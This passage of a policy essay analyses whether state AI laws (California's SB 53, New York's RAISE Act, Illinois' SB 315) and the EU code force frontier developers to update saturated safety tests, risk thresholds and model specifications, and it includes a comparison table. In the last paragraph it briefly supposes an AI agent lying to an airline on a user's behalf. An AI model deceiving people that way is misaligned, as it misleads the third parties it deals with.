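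### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk and what would lead it to update the document. It must review the framework at least once a year, update it as appropriate, and publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

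The company must also follow its framework and publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. Normally every three months, it must send the state a summary of its assessments of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

These duties make it harder to change a threshold quietly. But the law doesn't specify what counts as an adequate justification, and Anthropic's statement that it changed its novel weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern" might be enough. The law also doesn't require a test to leave room for higher scores. A company could satisfy the yearly review by reading its framework and deciding that no update was appropriate, then keep using a saturated test.

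SB 53 might indirectly restrict the use of outdated tests, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company knew that a test could no longer detect danger but cited it as proof of safety, the attorney general could argue that the company had misled the public. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Because experts disagree about which tests still work, a company could often rely on that exemption.

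New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it centres on a framework that companies must publish and keep under review. It also sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Officials who compare several companies' frameworks may notice when one company still relies on a test that the others have abandoned, but a review of the framework doesn't in itself make the company replace the test.

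Illinois' SB 315 goes further by providing for audits from 2028. These could help a great deal if auditors have to judge whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions. If they only check whether the company has followed its own framework, the audits will have the same limitation as Anthropic's yearly compliance review. The start date is also late for this field, since a company releasing a model every eight weeks would release about eight more between October 2026 and the beginning of 2028.

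Companies can limit the effect of all these laws by writing a separate document for legal purposes. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic's compliance document is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal use. The legal duty to review and explain changes may then apply only to the weaker document, leaving the company free to change the voluntary policy that contains its more demanding thresholds. Anthropic publishes changes to its voluntary policy because it promised to, but it could withdraw that promise.

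The state laws may also change. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress that, according to Mowshowitz, would override significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei, in a later essay, proposed five elements as a minimum for legislation and opposed broad federal override of state laws. A federal law could extend the duty to keep tests informative to the whole country, or it could replace the state duties with weaker ones.

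### Which mechanisms reach tests, thresholds and specifications

| Mechanism | Status in November 2026 | Tests | Thresholds | Specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement and headroom rules | Proposal | Removes exhausted tests from the evidence | No | No |
| Expiry dates that block release | Proposal | Yes, if results also expire | Forces a review | Forces a review |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | In use since February 2026 | Company publishes results; no minimum quality | Company states whether it has crossed them | No duty to revise |
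| External review under Anthropic's policy | Required only in narrow cases | Reviewers can criticise them | Reviewers can dispute the company's finding | Not a required subject |
| Embedded evaluators | METR at Anthropic; promised at OpenAI | Can examine and publish | Can examine and publish | Possible, but no power to require changes |
| Safety case for training to continue | Proposed by OpenAI | Only as part of the argument | Only as part of the argument | Only as part of the argument |
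| EU Code of Practice | In use; voluntary | Must be state of the art | Yearly assessment, or sooner | Developer gives the text to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No quality standard | Yearly review; reasons for material changes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No quality standard | Company must keep its framework under review | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Depends on what auditors examine | Depends on what auditors examine | Depends on what auditors examine |

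Thresholds get the most attention because they are part of the frameworks that legislators chose to regulate. Tests get less attention, and apart from the European code, the mechanisms already operating depend on someone noticing that a test no longer works and choosing to complain. A company could immediately adopt its own rule for retiring outdated tests, which would be more direct. Such a rule would also be the easiest to abandon, as Anthropic abandoned its promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance.

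The rules do less to force revision of specifications than of evaluations or thresholds. Under the European code, the developer's report must describe how it intends the model to behave, including which principles the model should follow and which requests it should refuse. The AI Office can therefore see whether a company has trained a new agent on old rules. But when a model gains an ability, such as making phone calls or delegating work to other agents, the code requires the company to add a rule only if the missing rule contributes to one of the severe risks that the code covers. For ordinary harm, such as an agent that lies to an airline on a user's behalf, revision still depends on complaints and on the developer's willingness to act on them.
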